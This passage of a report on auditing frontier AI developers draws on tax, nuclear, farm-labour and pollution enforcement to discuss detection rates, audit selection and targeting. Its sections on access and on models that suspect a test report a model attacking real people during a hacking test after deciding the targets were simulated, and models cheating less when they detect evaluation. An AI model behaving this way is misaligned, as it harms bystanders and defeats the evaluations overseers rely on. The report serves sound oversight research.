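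The basic version of the method also assumes that examiners never record evasion that didn't happen, and that the chance influences on evasion are independent of those on detection, though an extension drops the second assumption. Feinstein urges caution about the absolute detection rates because the equations for evasion and detection are hard to separate. And if an agency sends its best examiners to the taxpayers it suspects most, a comparison of examiners will mix their skill with the taxpayers' behaviour, unless the model includes whatever raised the suspicion.

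The small number of cases would be enough to make the method unworkable for AI developers. Feinstein required 15 cases before estimating an examiner's own detection rate. A team that audited two developers a year would need more than seven years to reach that number, and by then most of the models from its early audits would be out of use.

### Nuclear inspectors in four regions

The NRC has resident inspectors at nuclear plants and uses standard procedures to decide what counts as a finding, but the number of findings still depends heavily on the region. GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2013) compares the four regional offices from 2000 to 2012. The table covers only the less serious findings, which have very low safety significance.

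| Region | Reactors | Low-risk findings per reactor | Inspection hours per reactor | Findings per 1,000 hours | Reactors in fleets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 26 | 96.8 | 21,600 | 4.5 | 62% |
| Southeast | 33 | 57.1 | 16,100 | 3.5 | 94% |
| Midwest | 24 | 131.2 | 21,100 | 6.2 | 71% |
| West | 21 | 153.6 | 18,900 | 8.1 | 24% |

Reactors in the West had 2.7 times as many low-risk findings as those in the Southeast. NRC officials suggested several reasons, and GAO checked most of them. Inspectors in the West spent only 17% more hours on each reactor. Reactors in the West were about five years younger on average, although the officials thought that older reactors might have more findings. The western reactors had also spent no more time under increased oversight for poor performance.

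Ownership of reactors in fleets, or groups of plants run by one company, did fit the pattern. These companies often fix a problem at all their plants after inspectors find it at one, and the Southeast had the highest share of reactors in fleets while the West had the lowest. GAO could not say how much of the gap this explained.

Inspectors' habits may explain some of the rest. NRC officials, including some resident inspectors in the West, told GAO that the western office pursued low-risk findings more aggressively than the others. They said managers differed over when a problem was more than minor, and that offices could combine several issues into one finding or split one issue into several. The NRC had not comprehensively analysed the causes, but agreed to do so when GAO recommended it.

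The regions differed less in their numbers of serious findings, which is a reason to rank firms by serious violations where there are enough of them, as the model for hazardous waste sites did. With six developers and one or two audits a year, there would probably be too few.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, the NRC's senior managers once estimated that inspectors witness or otherwise evaluate only 5% of a nuclear plant's activities each year. Inspectors could detect much more than 5% of serious problems, since they concentrate on the equipment that matters most. But they could detect less than 5% of the problems in activities they seldom watch.

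### A second look at New York's hiring algorithms

Comparing two reviews of the same material shows more directly what inspectors miss. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and to publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of that enforcement.

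DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the city had checked 32 published bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and identified at least 17 potential problems. If all 17 were real and included the one the city had identified, the city found at most 6% of the problems. Even if only half were real, it would have found only about 12%.

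Both reviews used documents that companies had already published, so the department did not lack access. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Checking published documents is about the easiest kind of AI audit, and counting gaps in system cards would be the same kind of work. Reviewers with different checklists could produce very different counts for the same developer.

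The city also relied on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller criticised incomplete documentation. Gaps in documentation also make detection harder to estimate, because the analyst needs to know who carried out each check and what it covered.

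### Estimating the total from two teams

If two teams audit the same developer without sharing their results, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how much both missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 problems and the second finds 10, and that 4 of these are the same. The second team found a third of the problems that the first team had found. If it also found a third of all the problems, its 10 findings imply a total of 30:

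estimated total = (first team's count × second team's count) / number in common = (12 × 10) / 4 = 30

Together the teams found 18 different problems, so about 12 remain. Wildlife researchers use the same formula to estimate animal populations from two rounds of catching animals. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* applies it to software inspections, in which several people look for defects in the same program.

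A small overlap makes the estimate imprecise. If there are 30 problems and the teams work independently, the overlap will be between 2 and 6 about 95% of the time, which gives estimates between 60 and 20. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. The teams also have to agree on which findings are the same. If they describe one shared problem so differently that nobody matches them, the overlap falls from 4 to 3 and the estimate rises to 40.

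The formula assumes that every problem is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a developer has 10 obvious problems and 40 subtle ones, and that each team has a 0.8 probability of finding each obvious problem and a 0.1 probability of finding each subtle one. Each team will find about 12 problems, and they will have about 7 in common, nearly all of them obvious. The estimate is then about 21, although there are 50 problems. If neither team can find the subtle problems at all, each will find about 8 problems, with about 6 in common. The estimate is then about 10, and the large overlap makes it look reliable.

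For software inspections, *A Comprehensive Evaluation* recommends the jackknife, a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. The simplest version starts with the number of different problems that the teams found, then adds a share of those that only one team found (half with two teams, four fifths with five), because such problems are a sign that others remain. In the example with 50 problems, the jackknife gives about 22 with two teams and 37 with five. These estimates are better than the basic formula's but still too low, and few regulators could send five teams to the same company.

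The formula will instead give far too high a total if one team specialises in information security and the other in governance, because they will have few findings in common even if each has found nearly everything in its own field. The two teams therefore need the same scope.

If a body can do only two audits a year, having a second team repeat one of them leaves no capacity to audit another developer that year. The body could use less capacity by having the second team repeat only part of the audit, such as the review of incident records.

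### Access to frontier developers

An outside auditor of a frontier developer usually sees only what the developer has agreed to show, whereas a farm inspector can walk through the workers' housing and talk to them. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much auditors can see and how far they have to trust the company.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Current status |
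|---|---|---|
| 1 | Examine particular systems within a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Best current practice |
| 2 | Use more non-public information and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Take less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Monitor continuously and rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

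Above the lowest level, access can include training processes, governance records, the allocation of computing power and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues want access to be proportional to an audit's scope and the assurance it should provide.

Violation counts are not comparable between audits with different levels of access. Suppose two developers each have 12 violations, 4 in public products and 8 in internal practices, and auditors find half of the violations they have access to. The developer that opens its internal records will have 6 recorded violations, and the one that shows only its public products will have 2. An analyst could add the level of access to the detection equation, but this works only if access is unrelated to violations, and a developer that chooses what to show may withhold the areas where it has the most violations.

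Internal deployment, a company's own use of its unreleased models, is especially hard to audit. If auditors don't know that a model exists, they have almost no chance of finding violations in its use. A two-team estimate will also leave out these violations, because both teams will miss the same model.

Auditors also lack settled standards for what to record. NRC inspectors disagreed about what was more than minor even with written criteria. Standards for outside assessment of AI companies are only beginning to emerge, according to Brundage and colleagues. Such standards would have to address incidents like one in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. During a test of hacking ability, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test.

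Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. One auditor might dismiss such an attack as an artefact of the test, while another might record it as a failure. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that the setting is simulated. If only some auditors follow this advice, their counts will differ for the same behaviour.

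### Models that suspect a test

Some violations depend on how a model behaves, and a model may behave better when it has signs that someone is testing it. An employer can also improve its conduct before an inspection, but an inspector can still check payslips from earlier months. An auditor who relies on a test sees only how the model behaved during that test.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which a line added to a task told the model that the task measured the behaviour of AI agents. With that line, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated much less often, while its predecessor's behaviour hardly changed. The same test could therefore detect a smaller share of the newer model's misconduct, and the developer's record would seem to improve from one release to the next.

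Differences between developers could distort a ranking in the same way. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. At the start of that period, an auditor comparing a Chinese and an American developer would have been testing models that differed in how readily they recognised a test. How much this matters depends on whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test, which they don't always do.

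Monitoring models during real use could help, since a model should be less likely to treat a real task as a test. Developers already use one AI model to check another's actions and written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### What better audits could repair

Rotating audit teams would help show whether a high violation count comes from a strict team or a bad developer. Suppose team 1 always audits developer P and records 8 violations, while team 2 always audits developer Q and records 4. P may be worse, or team 1 may be stricter. If the teams swap, and team 2 records 4 violations at P while team 1 records 8 at Q, the difference comes from the teams. But a swap shows only which team finds more violations, and both teams could still be missing most of them.

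The swap would also need more data than this to be convincing. Team 1 has 16 findings in total and team 2 has 8, but two equally strict teams would split 24 findings at least this unevenly about 15% of the time. The developers must also stay much the same between the two rounds, which is more likely if both rounds take place in the same month than if they are a year apart.

Repeat audits can correct the ranking of H and E if violations persist and auditors miss them by chance. After two audits, auditors can expect to have found 3.6 different violations at H and just under 3 at E, so H ranks higher. After five, the expected totals are 6.7 for H and 3 for E. But if auditors miss a violation because they can't see the relevant records, they will miss it every time. And violations that involve models the developer soon replaces may be gone before the second audit.

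A second audit can also reveal violations that the first one missed. If the auditors find three violations and dated records show that two of them existed at the time of the previous audit, then that audit missed at least two. Auditors need internal records, such as system logs and minutes of safety decisions, to date the violations, so repeat audits are more informative when auditors have deep access.

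Deeper access raises the share of violations that audits detect. It improves a ranking most when every developer has to give the same access, because detection rates then differ less between developers. The European Commission could secure this by using its evaluation powers in the same way at each company. A full inventory of internal models, checked against records of computing use, would make it harder for a developer to leave a model out of an audit.

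None of these changes would settle what counts as a violation. The auditing body would also need written rules on when to combine or split findings, and it could have two auditors classify the same findings separately to see how often they agree. Even then, a regulator should act on a gap between two records only if differences in detection are unlikely to explain it. A developer with 12 recorded violations has committed more violations than one with 4 unless auditors are more than three times as likely to find each of the first developer's violations. That threefold gap is slightly larger than the gap between nuclear regions, but much smaller than the one between the two reviews of New York's bias audits.

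## How the choice of whom to inspect shapes the record

A developer that is never audited will have no recorded violations, however good the auditors are. The record therefore depends on selection, which is how an agency decides which firms to inspect. If inspectors have mostly visited one kind of firm, a model fitted to their findings may reflect where they went instead of where the violations are. Farm data show how large this problem can be, because a legal-aid group has been visiting farm workers in some of the same US states as federal investigators.

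### Outcomes that nobody observed

A data set has selective labels when it contains outcomes only for the cases that someone decided to examine. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies a medical example, in which doctors order a laboratory test for some patients and the data set lists everyone else as healthy. Doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on such data may recommend fewer tests for women, which would keep the data skewed.

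The same thing can happen with inspections. Let y be 1 if a firm has a violation and 0 if it doesn't, and let t be 1 if inspectors visit and 0 if they don't. If inspectors find every violation at the firms they visit, and the agency treats all other firms as clean, the data contain y × t instead of y. The table shows two invented groups of firms that break the rules equally often.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
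|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Firms with a violation | 500 | 500 |
| Firms inspected | 400 | 100 |
| Firms with a recorded violation | 200 | 50 |
| Recorded violators as a share of all firms | 20% | 5% |
| Recorded violators as a share of inspected firms | 50% | 50% |

A model fitted to all 2,000 firms would rate group 1 as four times as risky, only because inspectors went there four times as often. Fitting the model only to the inspected firms fixes the problem in this example, but it wouldn't if inspectors acted on information missing from the data. Suppose 100 farms look identical in the data and 30 break the rules. Inspectors follow tips to ten farms and find violations at eight. A model fitted to those ten visits would predict violations at 80% of the farms, rather than the true 30%.

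Jafari and colleagues' farm model covers only investigated cases, so it doesn't count unvisited farms as clean, but its structural zeros cause a similar problem.

### Two lists of farm employers

*Can we Use Local Outreach to Improve Equity in Federal Oversight?* (Johnson, Shackney and colleagues, 2021) starts from all employers with approval to hire H-2A workers, including those that nobody had investigated. It links each approved job from 2014 to early 2021 to the Wage and Hour Division's investigations. The public data have no common identifier for employers, so the study matches names and cities within each state, allowing for differences in spelling.

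The models were fit to 77,759 job records from 13,838 employers. Only 926 of the records (1.2%) had an investigation whose findings covered the job's start date. Investigators found H-2A violations in 755 of those 926 cases (82%). A model of recorded violations among all employers would be very close to a model of investigations, because investigators recorded violations in most of the jobs they investigated and in none of the jobs they did not investigate.

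The researchers predicted investigations directly. They gave their models 696 factors, such as the type of work, the agent who prepared the application and the population of the surrounding area, then tested the models on employers left out of the fitting. The best models predicted investigations fairly well nationwide. In one of these, most of the strongest predictors were places and agents, and the strongest was a location in Vass, a small town in North Carolina. Employers in areas with more white residents also had a higher risk of investigation. The researchers doubt that this is because of which industries the division targets, and suggest that it may reflect who reports problems. An agency that used these predictions to look for violators would mostly send investigators back to the kinds of places they already visit.

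To see what federal investigators might be missing, the team used records from Texas RioGrande Legal Aid, which gives free legal help to farm workers in seven southern states. Its staff visit workers' housing during the season, and 82% of its farm-worker cases come from sources other than its hotline. It asks each worker who seeks help to name the employer involved.

The two organisations flagged largely different employers. Federal investigators had looked into 194 and the legal-aid group had records on 366, but only nine appeared on both lists. This overlap is no larger than chance would produce. If each organisation had picked the same number at random from the roughly 5,400 employers in the data for the seven states, they would have had about 13 in common. Because the two organisations looked in different places, the formula for combining two audit teams' findings fails here. It would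 estimate (194 × 366) / 9, or about 7,900 employers with problems, which is more than the number of employers in the data.

The exact overlap is uncertain. Name matching can miss employers that belong on both lists, and an investigation counted only if its dates fitted a particular job. The 185 may also be a count of job records rather than employers, since the study reports the same number of records with a federal investigation in these states. With fewer employers, the overlap would be close to what chance would produce.

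Johnson, Shackney and colleagues also tried to predict which of the two organisations would flag an employer in the seven states. They fitted models to 21,407 job records, of which 861 were linked to a legal-aid record and 141 to a federal investigation. The models failed, predicting either that every job would be flagged or that none would. A model that always predicts "no federal investigation" would be right for 99.3% of these records but would not help in choosing whom to inspect.

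A simpler regression with 95 factors did show differences between the two lists. Employers in areas with many Hispanic men aged 45 to 54 were more likely to have a legal-aid record but less likely to face a federal investigation. The researchers suggest that the group's outreach may focus on large, visible farms there.

The legal-aid list is biased too. With limited time and money, the group concentrates on larger employers, and it reaches few herders and livestock workers because their housing is hard to get to. It has no legal right to enter a workplace, so it often depends on workers to come forward. Its records are allegations, whereas the federal data distinguish investigations that found violations from those that didn't. The comparison shows that federal investigations miss many employers that workers complain about, but not which list comes closer to the true pattern of violations.

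### How rarely workers complain

Waiting for complaints would also give an agency a biased list. Johnson, Shackney and colleagues cite an estimate that the Wage and Hour Division receives one worker complaint for every 130 violations, on average. At a farm where workers are half as likely to complain, it would take 260 violations to produce one. A ranking by complaints therefore depends on workers' willingness to complain as well as on employers' behaviour.

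H-2A workers have strong reasons to stay silent. They depend on their employer for a visa, and many come with relatives or friends and fear that one person's complaint will lead to retaliation against the whole group. Legal organisations report that workers often bring them a case only after losing the job.

Complaints still generally lead inspectors to more dangerous workplaces, according to research on workplace safety that the study also cites. But the same research found that as the Hispanic share of the population rises, complaints become rarer and injuries more common. Complaints can therefore help an agency choose among workplaces where people feel able to complain, while drawing its attention away from those where they don't.

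### How one early result can decide later audits

A targeting rule can create this kind of bias even if the first inspections were fair. Suppose developers J and L both have a true rate of 4 findings per audit. Auditors visit each once and record 5 findings at J and 3 at L. If findings follow a Poisson distribution, two developers with this same rate will record different numbers about 86% of the time by chance alone.

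From then on, the regulator can do only one audit a year, and it chooses the developer with the worse record. In the table, each new audit of J finds 4 violations, the expected number.

| New audits of J | J's total | J's average per audit | L's total | L's average per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 13 | 4.3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 4.2 | 3 | 3.0 |
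| 10 | 45 | 4.1 | 3 | 3.0 |

If the regulator ranks developers by total findings, J's lead over L grows from 2 to 42, although the two companies behave identically. Even if J fixed every problem and passed all later audits, it would still have more findings than L, because a total never falls.

Ranking by the average number of findings per audit removes this growing gap. J's average moves towards the true rate of 4, and one audit with no findings would bring it down to 2.5, so the auditors would go to L the following year. But if J's behaviour doesn't change, its average has only about a 13% chance of ever falling below 3. Otherwise, the regulator never audits L again and never learns that its estimate for L is too low.

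The remaining error mostly makes developers look better than they are. If a first audit makes a developer look worse than it is, further audits correct the estimate, but if it makes the developer look better, the auditors following the rule go elsewhere and the estimate stays wrong. A developer with a true rate of 6 has a 15% chance of recording three findings or fewer at its first audit. In L's place, such a developer could avoid further audits for years despite being worse than J.

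Partial pooling reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. With the prior from the earlier example (an average of 4 findings per audit, worth half an audit), the first estimates are 4.7 for J and 3.3 for L, instead of 5 and 3. The estimates are closer together, but L's still won't change until someone audits L.

### Investigations of companies that disclosed incidents

The first investigations of AI developers could start the same process. The European Commission's planned cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed the summer's break-ins themselves. In October the Commission asked, among other things, whether the incidents had affected any organisations in the EU, according to Stanciuc. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

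The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed the same two companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* says an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and that the agency is looking for possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. The investigation also covers other AI companies, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

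Constantin reports that the European Commission sent its first requests under its new powers to providers of the most advanced models around the world, not only to companies that had disclosed incidents. Among other things, it asked whether they run models in environments that the models can't break out of. If the Commission asks every provider the same questions, it can compare their answers. Selection begins at the next step, when it decides which answers to investigate further and which companies to evaluate in depth.

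Starting with known incidents makes sense because they are serious and regulators can find evidence about them. But problems would arise if an analyst later put the findings into a count model. Suppose investigators find three violations at each of two developers that disclosed incidents, and nobody has investigated four others. The analyst could enter the four uninvestigated developers in the data in at least two ways, and both can mislead.

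If the analyst enters zeros for the developers that were not audited, the average is one violation per developer, and disclosure appears to predict violations perfectly. The model would also associate violations with anything else the two companies that disclosed had in common, such as high revenue or signing the Code of Practice. An analyst using the model would then choose one of those two companies for the next audit.

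If the analyst treats the counts for the other four companies as missing and pools the data, each of the four gets an estimate of three violations. That could be far too high, because the two investigated companies came to regulators' attention through serious incidents. Counting the four as having zero violations underestimates them if they have undiscovered violations, while pooling overestimates them if they have fewer violations than the two investigated companies. The data can't show which is the case.

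The more often companies disclose their incidents, the more we can infer from one company's silence. Suppose half of all developers have a serious incident in a given year, and each affected developer discloses it with the probability shown below.

| Chance that a developer discloses its incident | Chance that a silent developer had an incident |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
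| 10% | 47% |

A developer's silence is good evidence that nothing happened if disclosure is nearly certain, but if disclosure is rare, a silent developer is almost as likely to have had an incident as any other. Nobody outside the companies knows which row of the table is closest to the true disclosure rate, and the rate may differ between companies. Counting disclosed incidents against a company also gives others a reason to stop disclosing.

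### A simulation of competing reports

Selection can also happen before a regulator opens any investigation, when its staff decide which reports to read. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), two of whom work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, simulated this stage in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*. They expect reports about general-purpose AI to exceed what supervisors can handle. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, recorded about 20 AI incidents and hazards a month in 2018 and more than 500 by late 2023. In the study's worst-case forecast, the number passes 2,500 a month by 2030.

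Reports in the simulation come from three sources. Ordinary users send 25 a month on average, organised crowdsourcing projects send 12, and experts send 5. Each report has an accessibility, a, between 0 and 1, which describes how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem, and a potential damage, d. The supervisor combines them into a priority score:

priority = log(1 + a × d)

The logarithm keeps a few extreme reports from dominating the scores, but doesn't change their order.

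Cebrian and colleagues compared four ways to choose the next report:

- take reports in the order they arrive;
- choose at random;
- start with the highest priority score;
- balance high scores against coverage of different types of risk, such as privacy, security and bias.

The third and fourth rules dealt better with high-impact risks, especially those that experts had reported, but they could neglect wider problems that ordinary users had reported. In the simulation, people whose reports get little attention may also send fewer of them. The supervisor then sees even less of the problems they would have described and, as on the farms, can mistake a lack of reports for a lack of problems.

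Part of the result follows from the inputs Cebrian and colleagues chose. They assigned expert reports the greatest potential damage, with a scale of 500 compared with 100 for user reports. Although expert reports describe less accessible problems, the difference in damage is large enough to give them higher average scores. The researchers chose these values to resemble earlier studies of reporting and did not measure how serious each source's reports are. They also applied the framework to several real data sets, including one with over a million ChatGPT conversations, more than 150,000 of which had been identified as toxic.

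The simulation ranks reports about risks instead of companies, so it doesn't show which developer to audit. But it suggests that a regulator should keep the reports it sets aside and note where they came from. If nearly all reports about one developer come from its own staff and nearly all those about another come from users, a difference between the two counts may be due more to who is reporting than to the companies themselves.

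### Random audits as a source of data

Inspecting a random sample of the firms that a rule neglects is the most direct way to learn about them. Johnson, Shackney and colleagues recommend this for H-2A employers because it would give a less biased measure of how common violations are. Researchers have also used OSHA's random draws to estimate how inspections affect injuries.

Random selection doesn't require giving every firm the same chance. An agency can inspect riskier firms with a higher probability and correct for this afterwards, as the study also suggests. If p is the probability that a firm is chosen, each violation found there counts as 1/p violations:

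estimated total = sum of (violations found / p) over the inspected firms

Suppose an industry has 20 firms that the agency considers high-risk and 80 that it considers low-risk. The agency inspects each high-risk firm with a probability of 0.5 and each low-risk firm with a probability of 0.1, and visits 10 high-risk and 8 low-risk firms. Inspectors find 60 violations at the high-risk firms and 16 at the low-risk firms. Dividing each count by the probability of inspection gives an estimated total of 60/0.5 + 16/0.1 = 280 violations, or 2.8 per firm. Without this correction, the average would be 76/18, or about 4.2 per firm, which is about 50% too high.

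The method fails when some firms have no chance of inspection, because weighting cannot make up for missing data on firms that nobody visits. It also becomes very imprecise when the chance is small. If a developer has 4 violations and a 10% chance of an audit, it adds 40 to the estimated total in one year out of ten and zero in the other nine. The long-run average is correct, but with six developers the estimate for any one year would be nearly useless.

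Random audits also take up a large share of capacity when a body can do only a few audits. A body that can do two a year might use one for the developer at the top of its ranking and one for a random choice among the other five. The random audit would then use half its capacity, while an agency that does thousands of inspections could set aside a much smaller share. If the top developer stays the same, each of the others still has a 51% chance of going three years without an audit. Even so, random audits would give the body some chance to correct a mistaken estimate for any developer, which the ranking alone does not.

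Choosing models to evaluate purely at random might not meet the conditions in Article 92 of the EU AI Act. The Commission could more easily randomise its requests for documents, for instance by asking every frontier developer for its safety records from one randomly chosen week. Every company would then contribute data, and none could know the week in advance. But the Commission would still depend on the companies to supply complete records.

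### Auditing where the uncertainty is greatest

A regulator can also direct some audits towards developers it knows little about without choosing them at random. One standard method, called exploration, ranks developers by the upper end of the plausible range for their violation rate instead of by the estimate itself. A wide range then moves a developer up the list.

In the earlier example, pooled estimates ranked developer B first and C, which auditors had never visited, last. Ranking by the upper ends of the 95% ranges puts C first (11.1), A second (10.5) and B last (8.7).

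The same method would bring auditors back to L. After the first audits, the upper ends are 8.7 for J and 6.8 for L, so the auditors choose J. If the next two audits of J each find 4 violations, its upper end falls to 7.4 and then to 6.7. L's upper end is now slightly higher, so the auditors return to L in the third year, when otherwise they might never have returned.

This is a much better use of scarce audits than repeatedly checking J, but the ranges depend on the prior, and six developers are too few to estimate it. Auditors would reach unfamiliar companies sooner under a prior that allows for very bad developers than under one that assumes most developers are alike. The rule also always picks the developer at the top, so the others have no known probability of selection, and the weighting formula above can't turn the audit findings into an estimate for the whole industry.

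### What statistical corrections assume

An analyst can try to correct for how past cases were selected. Chang and Wiens propose a method that fits a model to the tested cases, then uses it to estimate the probability of a positive outcome for each untested case. A second model estimates how likely each case was to be tested. The method then refits the first model, lowering its predictions for untested cases that closely resemble tested ones, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

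In simulations and on hospital data about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, this method reduced bias between groups compared with other methods, without making the overall ranking of patients less accurate. The simulated data sets had 20,000 people for fitting the models and another 20,000 for each of two rounds of checks.

The correction assumes that the known factors are enough to predict the outcome. For AI audits, this means the regulator must not have chosen whom to investigate using information about violations that the analyst lacks. An investigation prompted by a confidential whistleblower report would break this assumption. The basic version also assumes that a test reveals the truth, but audits miss some violations. And it can't estimate outcomes for cases that had no chance of being tested. If regulators investigate only companies that disclose incidents, the data can't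 be used to estimate violations at a company that never discloses.

Regulators can make later corrections easier by recording why they opened each audit. Johnson, Shackney and colleagues ask the Labor Department to separate investigations that began with a complaint from those it started on its own initiative, perhaps only in internal data so that employers can't use the information to avoid scrutiny. An AI regulator could likewise record whether each audit followed a disclosure, a complaint, a ranking or a random draw. It could then compare developers using only audits that began the same way, although with one or two audits a year, it would need a long time to collect enough of any kind.

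## How developers respond to a rule based on their record

A ranking that predicts violations poorly can still reduce them. If developers know that a bad record brings more audits, they have a reason to keep a good one. They also have a reason to make their record look better than their conduct, which can make the ranking's data unreliable.

### Harrington's two groups

In the 1980s economists noticed that firms often complied with EPA regulations even though the agency rarely pursued the violations it found and its penalties were small next to the cost of complying. In 1988 Winston Harrington offered an explanation that relies on firms' records. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, describe his model and test it in a laboratory.

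The agency divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group. A firm in the lenient group moves to the strict group if inspectors catch it in a violation. Once there, it has a chance of moving back each time it passes an inspection. The table uses figures from one version of the experiment, in which complying costs a firm 200 per period.

| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
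| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine for violating | 10 | 150 |
| What moves a firm to the other group | An inspection that finds a violation | A clean inspection, nine times out of ten |

A firm that thought only about the current period would violate in both groups, since 200 is more than either expected fine. But a strict firm that complies has a 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% chance of moving to the lenient group. To see what that is worth, let V₁ and V₂ be the total expected costs, from now on, of a lenient and a strict firm that violate when lenient and comply when strict. If a cost next period matters 90% as much as the same cost now, then

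V₁ = 10 + 0.9 × (0.2 × V₂ + 0.8 × V₁)

V₂ = 200 + 0.9 × (0.45 × V₁ + 0.55 × V₂)

The solution is V₁ ≈ 599 and V₂ ≈ 877, so leaving the strict group saves about 277. Complying costs a strict firm 50 more than the expected fine, but the chance of leaving is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 277, or about 112. The firm therefore complies, even though it would not do so for the fine alone. Economists call this enforcement leverage.

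If only one in ten clean inspections returned the firm to the lenient group, the chance of returning would be worth about 26, and the firm would violate. A count that never falls gives a developer with a high total even less reason to comply, because it gains nothing from a clean audit. The rule therefore deters only if old violations eventually count for less.

In this example, a record of past violations predicts compliance. Inspections always find a violation at firms in the lenient group and never at firms in the strict group. If the agency judged its rule by the share of inspections that find violations, it would move its inspectors to the lenient group, which would remove the reason to comply. In the long run, about 31% of such firms are in the strict group and complying, and the agency inspects 29% of all firms per period. If it inspected every firm at that rate and fined violators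 300, the expected fine would be 88 and no firm would comply.

However, the deterrence argument doesn't require the agency to choose firms by their record. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, derived a rule that moves firms into the strict group at random and lets them out only after a clean inspection. This rule needs fewer inspections than Harrington's. Firms in the strict group comply because doing so lets them leave it, and a regulator can offer that incentive to firms chosen at random.

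Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the part of firms for small amounts of money. With the figures above, students violated 89% of the time in the lenient group and 37% in the strict one. When a clean inspection seldom returned a student to the lenient group, the strict group's violation rate rose to 49%. The students responded in the direction the model predicts, but much less sharply, since the model predicts a rate of either 0% or 100% in each group.

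### Escalating scrutiny of air polluters

The best evidence from real firms comes from the EPA's enforcement of air-pollution law. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) studied how the agency treats plants with worse records more severely. Their working paper uses data on 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. The EPA classes plants with serious or repeated violations as high priority violators, and they keep that status until they resolve every outstanding violation.

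| Plant's status | Chance of inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

Worse violations could explain part of the rise in fines, so the table alone doesn't show that escalation works. The researchers therefore modelled each plant's decision to invest in pollution control or put up with the scrutiny, and estimated the costs that best explained the plants' choices. Assuming every plant had the same costs, they estimated that investing cost a plant the equivalent of about $480,000 in fines. Each quarter as a high priority violator cost it the equivalent of about $10,900, on top of the actual fines and inspections.

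Blundell and colleagues then simulated a policy that treats all violators alike. If total fines stayed the same, the damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To keep the damage the same, the EPA would have to raise fines by 519%.

These results come from a model and depend on how much plants differ. In the working paper's version with identical costs, pollution damage rises by only about 21%. The simulations also change fines and the burden of high priority status but not the inspection policy, so they support escalating penalties more than escalating inspections, which is all that a ranking of whom to audit provides.

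Other studies suggest that inspections deter mainly when they lead to fines. *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. Injuries fell by 22% over the few years after an inspection that imposed a penalty, while inspections without one had no apparent effect. In a study of water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two thirds in the following year. An additional inspection had a small effect by comparison, and they detected no effect from sanctions other than fines.

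### Injury logs that kept inspectors away

OSHA has used numbers supplied by firms to decide whether to inspect them. In late 1981, its inspectors began reading a plant's injury log on arrival. If the plant's rate of injuries that caused lost working time was below the national average for manufacturing, they could leave without inspecting the workplace.

Some states and industries did not use this procedure. *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries* (Ruser and Smith, 1988) compared changes in reported injuries with and without it at 3,059 plants that OSHA had not inspected. Reported injury rates fell by an estimated 5% to 14% at plants where the procedure could apply. A follow-up study (Ruser and Smith, 1991) found no evidence that inspections or the threat of them reduced injuries, which makes safer workplaces a less likely explanation for the fall.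 It again found signs of under-reporting at uninspected plants, but not at inspected ones.

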